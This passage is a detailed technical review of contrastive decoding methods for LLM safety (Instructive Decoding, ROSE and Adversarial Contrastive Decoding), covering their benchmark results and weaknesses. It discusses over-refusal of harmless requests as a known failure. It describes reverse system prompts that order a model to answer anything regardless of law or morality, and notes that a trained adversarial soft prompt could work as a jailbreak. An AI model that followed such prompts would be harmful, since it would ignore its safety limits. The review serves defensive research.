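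Results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects where each answer is either right or wrong, support the method better. With the opposite instruction, the 3B model went from 43.53% to 46.85%, the 770M model from 32.16% to 33.79% and OpenSNI-7B from 42.22% to 43.17%. When the negative run also kept the original instruction, with the opposite one in front of it, the 3B model reached only 43.88% and the 770M model fell slightly below its starting score, as the algebra would suggest. OpenSNI-7B, however, did no worse than with the opposite instruction alone, scoring 43.25%.

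The benefit was small when the prompt included two worked examples. At a contrast weight of 0.2, the opposite instruction raised the 770M model's score from 47.63 to 48.08, the 3B model's from 54.34 to 54.80 and Alpaca's from 37.06 to 37.79. Alpaca's results suggest that adding examples to the prompt, when they are available, is a simpler way to improve performance. Two examples raised its score by 13 points, compared with about 8 for Instructive Decoding without examples.

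### What got worse

The overall scores don't show the large gains and losses in individual categories. With the opposite instruction, only three of the 12 categories improved for all four models: cause and effect, textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and title generation. The table gives the change in points for seven categories.

| Category | 770M | 3B | 11B | OpenSNI-7B |
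|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | +1.8 | +2.2 | +3.9 | +5.7 |
| Textual entailment | +3.0 | +4.0 | +0.9 | +3.2 |
| Answerability | −3.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +7.9 |
| Question rewriting | +2.6 | −2.5 | +2.6 | +5.5 |
| Keyword tagging | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Coreference resolution | +4.0 | +1.8 | +2.0 | −9.3 |
| Word analogy | −1.6 | +5.8 | +3.3 | −8.8 |

OpenSNI-7B, the model with the highest overall score, had the two worst results. Its score on coreference resolution, working out what a word refers to, fell from 51.83 to 42.51 (the paper's list of categories misprints the task as "Coherence Resolution"). Its score on word analogy fell from 43.33 to 34.56. The other three noisy instructions caused losses of about the same size, so the wording of the opposite instruction can't be the cause.

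In some of its wrong answers, the model probably copied example words from the instruction. One coreference task asks the model to fill a blank with one of two objects from a sentence, and its instruction mentions "trophy" and "suitcase" as examples of objects. For a sentence about a computer that was too heavy for a desk, OpenSNI-7B wrongly answered "desk" with ordinary decoding and "suitcase" with Instructive Decoding. For a sentence about a patient who should exercise more, it answered "trophy" with Instructive Decoding.

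Kim and colleagues noticed that the method's wrong answers often contain words from the instruction, while ordinary decoding's wrong answers tend to contain words from the input. They describe the method's wrong answers as more focused on the instruction, but the pattern may simply result from the subtraction. It promotes tokens that are more likely with the real instruction than without it, whether those tokens follow the instruction or only repeat its words. "Suitcase" is promoted because it appears only in the instruction. "Computer", the right answer, loses part of its advantage because it appears in the input, which both runs share.

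The scoring may partly explain some of the other losses. When asked to make the question "What is the brightest star seen from earth?" less ambiguous, the 3B model without Instructive Decoding repeated it word for word, which Rouge-L rewards. With Instructive Decoding it wrote "Which constellation is the brightest seen from earth?", which attempts the task but changes the meaning. Kim and colleagues defend the word-analogy results in a similar way. Given "stir : spoon. spread : ?", the method produced "spatula", which is sensible, but the only accepted answer was "knife". A few chosen examples can't show how much of a nine-point fall comes from such answers, though human graders could have determined this.

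### Labels

Of the 119 tasks, 58 are classification tasks with a fixed set of permitted answers. For these, Kim and colleagues measured exact matches and introduced two other metrics. Label adherence is the share of answers that belong to the permitted set, whether or not they are correct. If the permitted answers are "True" and "False", then "False" counts even when the correct answer is "True". Label coherence is the share of answers that mean the same as the correct label, so "Correct" would count for "True". To measure it, they listed equivalents for each label by hand, taking some from the models' responses.

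Neither metric is enough alone, because a model that always answers "True" has perfect adherence, and a model can have high coherence while ignoring the required format. In ordinary decoding, the 11B model had more exact matches than the 3B model but did worse on both new metrics. With Instructive Decoding, the opposite instruction particularly improved the 11B model's coherence, while the shuffled instruction improved adherence more in larger models.

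The same preference for words from the instruction that produced "suitcase" can also lead the model to the right label. In one task the model must judge a piece of reasoning "Correct" or "Wrong", and the 3B model's ordinary scores were high for both "True" and "Correct". Only the real instruction specifies "Correct", so subtracting the scores from a run without that instruction favours "Correct" over "True".

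The method also made the 3B model less prone to giving one label to everything. This shift resembles the side effect Yin and colleagues found in image models. The concern is more pressing here because Wang and colleagues balanced the labels of the benchmark's test tasks. An even mix of answers does not raise accuracy by itself, since random guesses and a constant "True" both score 50% on a balanced true-or-false task. But if a model leans towards "True" and the correct answer to most of its close calls is "False", raising the score of "False" by the same amount on every question corrects more answers than it spoils. Kim and colleagues did not test such an adjustment as a control.

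They counted how often the method changes a token. For OpenSNI-7B with the opposite instruction, the two runs ranked different tokens first at 60% of steps in classification tasks and 23% in tasks that require longer text. They think the figure is lower for longer text because the negative run has to continue an answer that the contrast has already shaped. In both kinds of task, the subtraction changed only about 7% of tokens, mostly where the model's prediction under the real instruction was uncertain. At least at a weight of 0.3, the contrast therefore mainly decides between tokens that were already close in probability.

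### Comparison with a smaller amateur model

Kim and colleagues also compared standard contrastive decoding, in which the amateur model receives the same instruction as the expert, with a hybrid in which the amateur receives the opposite instruction. They tuned the settings for each version and reported the best results, so both sets of scores are somewhat optimistic.

With the 3B model as the expert and a 60-million-parameter amateur, standard contrastive decoding did slightly better than the hybrid. Kim and colleagues think such a small model understands the opposite instruction too poorly for it to matter. As the amateur grew, standard contrastive decoding got worse and the hybrid held steady. Even with an amateur larger than the expert, the hybrid's performance fell much less than that of standard contrastive decoding. A capable amateur that receives the real instruction gets many answers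 right, and subtracting its scores penalises those answers. When the amateur receives a bad instruction, greater capability does less harm and may help, because the model responds to the bad instruction more fully.

This is the paper's best argument for running one model under two prompts. Both runs use the same model, so they don't differ in model size and would give identical predictions under the same instruction. The contrast therefore has to come from the prompt.

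### No measurement of safety

Kim and colleagues did not measure harmlessness, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and they left models trained with human feedback for future work. The safety figures for Instructive Decoding come from Zhao and colleagues, who later used it as a baseline for ACD.

The method could even make a model less safe. If an instruction is harmful, such as a request for a phishing email, contrasting it with a noisy version should make the model follow it more faithfully. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better instruction-following could help people spread misleading narratives or manipulate public debate.

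## ROSE: subtracting the response to a reversed system prompt

Unlike Instructive Decoding, which alters the user's instruction, ROSE gives both runs the full request and changes only the system prompt. The subtraction therefore strengthens the effect of the system prompt's rules, not that of the request. Zhong and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024.

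### The safety prompt and its reversals

The positive run uses the safety prompt that Meta wrote for its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). The prompt bans harmful content and asks the model to be unbiased and positive, to explain the problem when a question makes no sense, and not to make things up when it doesn't know the answer. It was a common choice at the time, and *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as the default safety prompt. Meta stopped recommending it as a default after users complained that the models refused too many harmless questions.

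In the comparisons below, ordinary decoding also uses this prompt, which already makes the answers safer. The reported gains therefore measure what the subtraction adds beyond the prompt's own effect.

Zhong and colleagues made three kinds of reverse prompt from it. For the random-words version, they had ChatGPT replace the prompt's content with nonsense. The result keeps the original grammar but describes a "pineapple-scented juggler" and the rules for juggling marshmallows. Unlike the single random word that Kim and colleagues used, this is a coherent set of instructions. It doesn't ask for anything harmful, so the negative run is roughly the model without safety rules, with some bias toward circus topics.

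The second version swaps key words for their opposites. "Helpful" becomes "unhelpful", "honest" becomes "dishonest", and the ban on harmful content becomes a requirement to include some. Reversing the prompt word by word makes it confusing, because the assistant now has to be both dangerous and as unhelpful as possible. The most unhelpful reply to a dangerous question is arguably a refusal. If the model reads the prompt that way, refusals will score higher in the negative run, and the subtraction will penalise them.

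The third version, the manual rewrite, is the default and was used for all the results in this section. Zhong and colleagues describe it as a more fluent and understandable reversal, which either a person or ChatGPT can write without repeated tuning. It still calls the assistant unhelpful, but it adds an instruction never to disobey and always to answer, whatever religion, morality or the law would say. Nothing in the original prompt or the word-by-word reversal corresponds to that instruction, which is closer to what people write in jailbreak prompts. The manual rewrite did best in most of their comparisons, but it's hard to say whether the fluency or the added instruction was responsible.

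All the reversed prompts except the random one also tell the model to answer nonsensical questions wrongly and to share false information. The model is therefore less honest as well as less safe in the negative run, and the subtraction penalises both dishonest and unsafe output. The effect on honesty may be welcome, but it means that ROSE does not target safety alone.

### Following one request

Zhong and colleagues use the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb. One run uses the safety prompt as the system prompt, and the other uses the manual reverse prompt. In both runs, the request follows the system prompt, and a label marks where the assistant's answer should begin.

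The first token doesn't necessarily decide anything. Suppose that both runs strongly favour "I", which could lead to an answer or a refusal, so the program writes "I". At the next step the runs disagree. With invented logits, the positive run gives "can" 4.0 and "cannot" 3.2, so the safety prompt alone would have produced "I can". The negative run, under orders to answer everything, gives "can" 5.5 and "cannot" 0.5. With the contrast weight of 0.5 that ROSE uses for written answers, the final scores are

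$$\text{can: } 4.0 - 0.5 \times 5.5 = 1.25 \qquad \text{cannot: } 3.2 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.95$$

The program writes "cannot". After that, the two runs will probably agree on most words, and the answer ends as an ordinary refusal. The refusal was already likely under the model, and the method ranked it first without giving the model any new information about bombs or why the request is dangerous.

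Zhong and colleagues give two real examples in which Alpaca-7B refused an unsafe request with ROSE but not with ordinary decoding. Because they chose these examples, we need the benchmark results to judge how often this happens.

### The models and the tests

Zhong and colleagues tested ten models from five families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca, each in a 7B and a 13B version, had instruction tuning but no RLHF. They retrained the Alpaca models from Llama 2 because they found no official release. The other two families, InternLM-chat at 7B and 20B and Qwen-chat at 7B and 14B, had been trained with RLHF. The baseline was always greedy decoding.

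They used six safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Choose the right option in questions on seven subjects, such as ethics, illegal activities and mental health, in Chinese and English |
| CValues | 1,712 | Choose the more responsible option in questions that experts wrote for eight fields |
| DangerousQA | 200 | Respond to harmful questions that an older OpenAI model generated from six adjectives, such as "racist" and "illegal" |
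| HarmfulQA | 1,960 | Respond to harmful questions on ten topics, generated with ChatGPT |
| XSTest | 450 | Refuse 200 unsafe requests and answer 250 safe ones that resemble them |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | Respond to questions that a responsible model should decline, including requests for help with misuse, private information and misinformation |

The full CValues benchmark also has a set of adversarial safety prompts, but its developers had not released them, so Zhong and colleagues could use only the part about responsibility. A "safety" score on CValues here therefore measures whether a model gives responsible advice in fields chosen by experts, and is weak evidence of whether it would help somebody do harm.

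A program can mark the multiple-choice answers against a key. For written answers, Zhong and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge. It labelled each answer on DangerousQA and HarmfulQA as harmful or not, and each answer on XSTest as compliance, refusal or a mix of the two. They also used it to choose the better answer in pairs, with one answer from ROSE and one from ordinary decoding.

### Written answers

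ROSE made a clear difference to the written answers of both Alpaca models. The scores below are the percentage of answers judged harmless on DangerousQA and HarmfulQA, and the percentage of refusals on the unsafe part of XSTest. The last column gives the model's scores when it simply answered under the reverse prompt.

| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | ROSE | Reverse prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
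| Alpaca-7B | DangerousQA | 69.00 | 76.50 | 24.00 |
| Alpaca-7B | HarmfulQA | 66.68 | 75.46 | 36.84 |
| Alpaca-7B | XSTest, unsafe | 76.50 | 88.00 | 63.00 |
| Alpaca-13B | DangerousQA | 71.50 | 85.00 | 18.00 |
| Alpaca-13B | HarmfulQA | 60.31 | 74.29 | 26.38 |
| Alpaca-13B | XSTest, unsafe | 74.50 | 85.50 | 47.00 |

With ROSE, Alpaca-13B gave 30 harmful answers to the 200 DangerousQA questions, down from 57. Alpaca-7B failed to refuse 24 of the 200 unsafe XSTest requests, down from 47. On HarmfulQA, Alpaca-13B's harmful answers fell by about a third, but it still answered about a quarter of the questions harmfully. ROSE makes these models substantially safer, but not safe enough to be considered safe chatbots.

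The larger model gained more on two of the three tests. It also became more harmful under the reverse prompt, which fits Kim and colleagues' observation that a more capable model responds more fully to a bad instruction. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

The table covers every model for which Zhong and colleagues report such percentages. For the two Vicuna models, they report only the paired comparisons, on the same three tests and Do-Not-Answer. ROSE beat ordinary decoding in all of these comparisons and in those for the Alpaca models. But the judge had to decide which answer was more effective at refusing, considering how clear and consistent the refusal was. If both answers are harmless, the firmer refusal can still win. A high winning rate therefore doesn't show how many harmful answers ROSE prevented, and for Do-Not-Answer there is no other measure.

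Better evidence comes from another group, Zhao and colleagues. As a baseline for ACD, they subtracted the response to an opposite prompt they wrote by hand, which also told the model to follow any instruction. They tested a range of models on 100 questions from each benchmark. On HarmfulQA, the share of harmless responses rose from 36% to 94% for a version of Llama 2 tuned without safety examples, and from 27% to 78% for Bloom-7B, another weakly trained model. On DangerousQA, the Llama 2 version improved almost as much, from 36% to 91%, but Bloom-7B reached only 48%.

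Models with better safety training had less room to improve. Vicuna-13B rose from 91% to 99% on HarmfulQA, and Mistral-7B-Instruct from 96% to 98%. With 100 questions, Mistral's gain amounts to two answers and could easily be chance. The weaker Alpaca models gained much more, so their improvement was probably real.

### Multiple-choice questions

ROSE's gains were much smaller when the models had to choose an answer instead of writing one, even though the contrast weight was higher (0.7 instead of 0.5). On SafetyBench, ROSE improved every model's average score in both languages, but by an average of only 1.06 points for the 7B models and 1.10 for the larger ones. The largest gain was 3.7 points, for InternLM-chat-7B in Chinese, and several were about half a point.

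The results on CValues were a little better for three of the five models.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | ROSE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 68.81 | 72.49 | 3.68 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.89 | 67.82 | 2.93 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-7B | 80.37 | 84.22 | 3.85 |
| InternLM-chat-7B | 85.28 | 85.92 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 89.19 | 89.25 | 0.06 |

A gain of 0.06 points on 1,712 questions is one question. For InternLM-chat-7B it is eleven. Zhong and colleagues describe ROSE as bringing consistent gains to RLHF-trained models too, but for Qwen-chat-7B on this test "no change" would be more accurate. (Elsewhere in the paper, Vicuna-7B has a CValues score of 80.37 under ordinary decoding, the figure given here for Chinese-Alpaca-7B, so one of the two is presumably a copying error.)

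The changes in SafetyBench scores also varied by subject, which the averages obscure. Of the 140 scores for individual subjects, nine rose by at least five points, seven of them in offensiveness or in unfairness and bias. Most questions on these two subjects must offer only two options, because random guessing scores close to 50% on them and at most 36% on the rest. Yin and colleagues found that contrastive decoding could change scores on two-option questions just by making the model choose one answer more often. This may have happened with Vicuna-13B, which in English gained 7.3 points on offensiveness and lost 4.2 on unfairness and bias. A real improvement on one subject and a real decline on the other could also produce that pattern, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which happened.

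However, the multiple-choice tests give some evidence that ROSE does more than push every request towards refusal. Refusing scores no points on CValues, so the 3 or 4 points that Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca gain there can't come from more refusals.

### Choosing a safe answer and writing one

A method can prevent nearly half of a model's harmful answers and barely affect its choice of the safer option because these tests measure different things, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

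Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, tested this directly. They wrote safety questions on five topics, including fairness, privacy and legality, and gave each question to 14 models twice. The first time, the model wrote its own answer, which GPT-4 judged. The second time, it chose between a safe and an unsafe answer. Qwen-7B gave safe written answers to 97.3% of the questions but chose correctly on only 54.7%. For InternLM-7B the figures were 92.0% and 57.3%, and for a 13B version of Vicuna they were 96.0% and 58.7%.

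Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model passed a multiple-choice question only if it chose correctly in every ordering of the options, so a model that favoured option A would fail. As a control, the researchers prepared 100 ordinary science questions in both formats, and the average scores were close (76.2% for multiple choice and 81.5% for written answers). However, they describe the stricter rule only for the safety questions, so the control may not rule out this effect.

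Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in a second experiment by comparing each model with itself. They trained two models on the correct answers to the safety questions, after which both wrote safe answers every time. On the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, one improved from 17.3% to 29.3% and the other fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised a style of answering without understanding what makes an answer safe. Even if that goes too far, the results show that training can teach a model to write safe answers while hardly improving its ability to recognise them.

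The effects of the reverse prompt in ROSE suggest the same distinction. When Alpaca-7B answered under the reverse prompt, its score dropped by 45 points on DangerousQA but only 4.7 on CValues. For Alpaca-13B, the drops were 53.5 and 2.4 points. The manual rewrite is mostly an instruction to answer everything. That changes how the model should respond to a request for help with a crime, but in a multiple-choice question both options are answers, so picking either one satisfies the instruction.

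If the prompts hardly affect which letter the model ranks highest, there is little to subtract. Neither prompt supplies the missing knowledge if the model can't identify the more responsible advice. Written refusals depend more on the model's tendencies than on its knowledge. The model can often produce a refusal already, and the prompts strongly influence whether it does.

### ROSE against safety training

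Zhong and colleagues also compared ROSE with safety training. They tested four 7B models built on Llama 2. The base model had no instruction tuning. Alpaca had general instruction tuning. Safety-LLaMA had the same tuning with safety training added. Llama-2-chat is Meta's own chat model, with instruction tuning and RLHF. These are their scores on CValues:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | ROSE | Gain |
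|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 56.48 | 63.03 | 6.55 |
| Alpaca | 68.81 | 72.49 | 3.68 |
| Safety-LLaMA | 72.55 | 74.53 | 1.98 |
| Llama-2-chat | 75.82 | 79.56 | 3.74 |

On this test, adding a second run under a reverse prompt worked about as well as safety training. Alpaca with ROSE scored 72.49, one question short of the 72.55 that Safety-LLaMA scored with ordinary decoding.

This comparison doesn't show that ROSE can replace safety training in general, because it uses multiple-choice questions about responsibility, while safety tuning normally teaches a model to write safe responses to unsafe requests. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that CValues scores would reflect only a fraction of that benefit. A fair comparison would count harmful written answers from Alpaca with ROSE and from Safety-LLaMA without it, for instance on DangerousQA, but Zhong and colleagues don't report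 one. They tested written answers from Safety-LLaMA and Llama-2-chat only with a jailbreak prompt added to the questions, and they reported winning rates for ROSE over ordinary decoding.

Most people now start from a model that already has safety training, so ROSE's effect on such models is arguably more useful to know than its effect on models without it. Safety-LLaMA, which has this training, gained about half as much from ROSE as Alpaca did. If the two improvements had been independent, Safety-LLaMA with ROSE should have scored about 76.2 instead of 74.5, so ROSE seems to partly repeat what the safety training had already done.

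Llama-2-chat doesn't fit this explanation. It has the most extensive safety training of the four and still gained 3.74 points, or 64 questions, while Qwen-chat-7B, also trained with RLHF, gained one. Llama-2-chat may have gained more because it had more room to improve than Qwen-chat, which started at 89%. The positive prompt could also be a reason, since Meta provided it for Llama-2-chat, while Qwen-chat's developers provided no system prompt. A model that is more influenced by the prompt should also be more affected by its reversal. Nobody has separated these explanations, and this comparison includes too few models to do so.

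Later tests of written answers showed the same unevenness. In *AdaSteer*, a different group (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran ROSE on newer safety-trained models under jailbreak attacks. The share of attacks that failed increased by 42 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B but by less than 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. ROSE can evidently still help safety-trained models, but knowing that a model has been through RLHF is not enough to predict how much it will gain.

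### Limits that the researchers state

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the second run adds computation to every answer, and they leave speeding it up to future work. They also say they lacked the budget to test models above 20 billion parameters, and that results at a larger size, such as 70 billion, would make their case more convincing.

Elsewhere, the ROSE paper more optimistically suggests that the method has great potential for models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker than the stated test range of 7 to 20 billion parameters implies. The only model above 14 billion, InternLM-chat-20B, was tested on just one of the six safety benchmarks, the multiple-choice SafetyBench, where ROSE raised its score by 1.2 points in Chinese and 1.0 in English. The largest models whose written answers were examined had 13 billion parameters and had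 not been trained with RLHF.

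## Adversarial Contrastive Decoding: learning the two opposing prompts

ROSE has only three candidate reverse prompts, so a much better wording may exist. Zhang and colleagues (the same group as Zhao and colleagues) search for one by starting with a handwritten safe prompt and a handwritten bad one. An optimisation program then turns these into ACD's Safeguarding Prompt and Adversarial Prompt. They expected more extreme prompts to give a stronger contrast, and therefore safer answers after the subtraction.

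### Prompts made of numbers

A language model's first layer, the embedding layer, replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the later layers process. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A handwritten prompt can supply only the vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that can take any values, so it usually doesn't correspond to any text.

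Representing a prompt as vectors makes the search for a good one much easier. A word such as "unhelpful" can only be replaced with another word, not adjusted slightly to see whether refusals become less likely, and the number of possible combinations of words is enormous. The numbers in a vector can change by any amount, and backpropagation, the standard calculation in training, gives the direction in which to adjust all of them at once. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to adapting models with less computation, describes this as converting a discrete optimisation problem into a continuous one.

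ACD takes its training technique from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They froze all the weights of T5 and trained only the vectors in front of the input. Retraining the whole model worked better at small sizes, but the gap closed once models had billions of parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* reports that the two methods become comparable at about 10 billion. The models in ACD's main test are near that size, at 7 to 13 billion, although the T5 comparisons measured language understanding and not refusals.

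Very few numbers need training. For one mid-sized version of T5, performance levelled off at 20 vectors, or 0.002% of the model's parameters. ACD's prompts are longer because they start as full paragraphs of text. The safe one starts as the Llama 2 prompt that ROSE also used, which is about 80 words long. By a rough count, it has over 400,000 trainable numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, or less than 0.01% of the total.

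Zhang and colleagues wrote the bad prompt by replacing words in the safe prompt with their opposites and adding an order to follow every instruction. Its opening describes the assistant as "helpless" as well as harmful, so it has the same problem as ROSE's reversals, because a helpless assistant might well refuse. With a handwritten prompt, somebody has to notice this and fix it. Training can move the vectors away from whatever encourages refusals without anyone identifying the words responsible.

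Soft prompts have practical drawbacks. The operator can't check a soft prompt's instructions by reading it. Using one requires access to the embedding layer, which rules out services that accept only text. A soft prompt also works only with the model it was made for, because another model's embedding layer assigns different vectors to the same words. Anyone who obtains the Adversarial Prompt along with the model can use it as a jailbreak, though anyone with the weights could train their own in minutes.

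### Two hundred requests and six hundred responses

The training data starts with 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests written by ChatGPT. The researchers gave each request to Llama-2-uncensored, the version of Llama 2 tuned without safety examples, once with the safe prompt, once with the opposite prompt and once with no system prompt (the null prompt). This produced 600 request-response pairs.

They picked this model because it refuses and complies with unsafe requests fairly evenly, and the training needs examples of both. They then used ChatGPT to label each response "refused" or "accepted", and split the responses to unsafe requests into two sets by label. The responses to safe requests form a third set.

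| Training examples | Safeguarding Prompt | Adversarial Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request, refusal | Make more likely | Make less likely |
| Unsafe request, compliance | Make less likely | Make more likely |
| Safe request, response | Make more likely | Make more likely |

The bottom row has a weakness because a third of the responses to safe requests came from a model instructed to be helpless and harmful, and some of these were presumably bad answers or refusals. The published procedure has no step for removing them, so it also trains both prompts to make them more likely.

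Training takes a few minutes. It uses Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, with 16 examples at a time, and goes through the data five times. If each pass covers all 600 pairs, training makes about 190 small adjustments to each prompt. The operator trains the prompts once per model and then uses the same two for every request.

### The loss for the Safeguarding Prompt

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The Safeguarding Prompt's loss has one term for each set of examples. Write *x* for the request, *y* for the whole response, *y*ₜ for its *t*-th token and *y*₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens before it. *S* is the Safeguarding Prompt, and 𝔼 stands for the average over all tokens of all responses in a set. The refusal term covers unsafe requests that the model refused ($D_{HR}$):

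$$L_p = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{HR}}\big[\log P(y_t \mid S, x, y_{<t})\big]$$

This is the ordinary loss for training language models. It is small when the model, prompted with *S*, assigns high probability to each token of the recorded refusal. In the earlier example, "Sorry" had a probability of 34%, which would give a loss of 1.08. If a better prompt raised that probability to 85%, the loss would be 0.16.

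The compliance term covers unsafe requests that the model answered ($D_{HA}$):

$$L_n = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{HA}}\big[\log\big(1 - P(y_t \mid S, x, y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

Researchers call this an unlikelihood loss because it is small when the recorded tokens are improbable. If "Sure" has a probability of 63%, its loss is 0.99, and at 10% its loss is 0.11.

The ordinary-response term covers the safe requests ($D_S$) and has the same form as the refusal term:

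$$L_r = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\big[\log P(y_t \mid S, x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The full loss is $L_p + L_n + L_r$. In practice, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding also rescales the terms to account for the different sizes of the three sets.

The compliance term penalises every token of a compliant answer equally in form, without separating the dangerous part from the harmless words that make up most of it. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss with respect to a token's logit equals the token's probability, so training pushes down hardest on the most predictable tokens. In "Sure, here is a list of", the word "of" might have a probability of 99% given the words before it, so training pushes it down harder than "Sure". The other two terms counteract this by rewarding common words in refusals and in ordinary answers.

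### The mirrored loss, and what protects harmless requests

The Adversarial Prompt has the same loss with the two unsafe sets exchanged. With *A* for the Adversarial Prompt,

$$L_{AP} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{HA}}[\log P(y_t \mid A, x, y_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}_{D_{HR}}[\log(1 - P(y_t \mid A, x, y_{<t}))] - \mathbb{E}_{D_S}[\log P(y_t \mid A, x, y_{<t})]$$

The middle term may give ACD an advantage over a handwritten bad prompt, for which the contrast usually fades once a refusal has begun. The Adversarial Prompt is trained on whole refusals, so it also learns to make "cannot" unlikely after "Sorry, I". The two runs' predictions should therefore continue to differ further into the answer, which would make it harder for the model to apologise and then help anyway. This is an inference from the loss, and the ACD experiments don't measure how the contrast changes during an answer.

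If training used only unsafe requests, the Safeguarding Prompt could most easily reduce its loss by making the model refuse everything. The ordinary-response term penalises this, because refusing a safe request gives a low probability to the recorded answer. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* shows why over-refusal is a real risk. In its experiments on eight open models, the models' internal representations already separated harmful requests from harmless ones without any safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt hardly improved the separation, but moved the representations of both kinds of request in a similar direction, towards refusal.

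The same term is in the Adversarial Prompt's loss because a negative run that favors answering too strongly can make the model refuse a harmless request. Suppose that, on a harmless request, both runs put "Sure" four points ahead of "Sorry". At a contrast weight of 0.5, the final lead is 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, and the model answers. If the Adversarial Prompt instead raises the negative run's lead to nine points, the final lead is 4 − 0.5 × 9 = −0.5, and the model refuses. Training both prompts on the same responses to safe requests should prevent this by bringing the two runs closer together on those requests.

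This gives ACD a better chance of being selective than a handwritten reverse prompt that tells the model to answer everything. But ACD trains the two prompts separately, and neither loss compares the two runs or includes the subtraction or the contrast weight, so the runs can still diverge on harmless requests. The 100 safe examples also can't cover many of the requests that merely sound dangerous. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), whose experiments include the newer Qwen3 models, reports both over-refusal of harmless requests and unsafe answers to malicious ones when a contrast always pushes in a fixed direction. Those experiments used handwritten prompts, so they suggest that ACD may have the same problems but don't test it directly.

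### Whose responses the training uses

Llama-2-uncensored supplied the training responses for almost every model in the main test, including models from unrelated families such as Mistral and Bloom. Only Llama-3-uncensored supplied its own.

To see whether the source mattered, the researchers trained prompts for the two uncensored Llama models on responses from three different models: Llama-2-uncensored, Llama-3-uncensored and Guanaco-7B. They then measured harmless rates on three sets of harmful requests. These are the averages over the three sets:

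| Source of the training responses | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-uncensored | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 94.3% | 97.0% |

The source of the responses made almost no difference on average, though individual scores changed more, in no consistent direction. With responses from Llama-3-uncensored instead of its own, Llama-2-uncensored dropped from 96% to 90% on one set and rose from 93% to 100% on another. The researchers conclude that the prompts learn a general tendency to refuse or accept, not just one model's phrasing.

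That seems right, and a developer can evidently reuse one set of 600 pairs for many models, spending only the few minutes of training on each. But the test varied only the responses, so it doesn't show whether another 200 requests would work as well. That question is more important if the requests leave out some kind of harm.

### The main test

Zhang and colleagues tested ACD on seven models at a contrast weight of 0.5, with 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, HarmfulQA and DangerousQA, also appear in the ROSE tests. The others are AdvBench and Malicious Instruct, both from research on attacking models, and Beaver Test, from a project on safer reinforcement learning. ChatGPT judged whether each response was harmful and was told to count refusals of harmful requests as harmless.

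The baseline was ordinary decoding with the handwritten safe prompt. The researchers also tested two handwritten contrasts, one with no system prompt in the negative run and one with the opposite prompt. They call these Instructive Decoding, although they vary the system prompt and not the user's instruction.

On average, the harmless rate was 71.4% with the safe prompt alone, 85.4% with the better of the two handwritten contrasts and 92.4% with ACD. Of the 3,500 responses, about 1,000 were harmful with the safe prompt, 510 with the handwritten contrast and 265 with ACD. Subtraction with handwritten prompts, which needs no training, therefore accounts for two thirds of the 21-point improvement. Learning the prompts then removed almost half of the remaining harmful responses.

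The averages hide large differences between models. For the handwritten contrast, the table uses whichever version did better on that model.

| Model | Safe prompt only | Better handwritten contrast | ACD | ACD's lead over the contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4% | 86.2% | 92.2% | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 7.4 |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 60.2% | 75.6% | 15.4 |
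| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 83.0% | 92.2% | 9.2 |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 5.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | −0.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% | 1.2 |

(The paper prints leads of 8.0 and 6.6 points for Llama-2-uncensored and Guanaco-13B, which don't match its own scores.)

Llama-2-uncensored's failure rate fell from half to about one in thirteen, making it about as safe on these requests as Vicuna-13B with only the safe prompt. Vicuna had little room to improve. With the learned prompts, it gave two fewer safe responses out of 500 than with the handwritten contrast, a difference of 0.4 points, and Mistral gave six more, so the learned prompts made no clear difference for these two models.

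Bloom-7B gained the most from learned prompts but still gave harmful responses to about a quarter of the requests. It is a pretrained model without instruction tuning, so it may have little tendency to refuse that the subtraction could amplify. The paper reports a score of 29% for Bloom on AdvBench with the safe prompt, but this is probably an error, because both averages that include the score are correct only if it was 49%. If so, the two handwritten contrasts made Bloom less safe on AdvBench, lowering its score to 38% and 41%, while ACD raised it to 67%.

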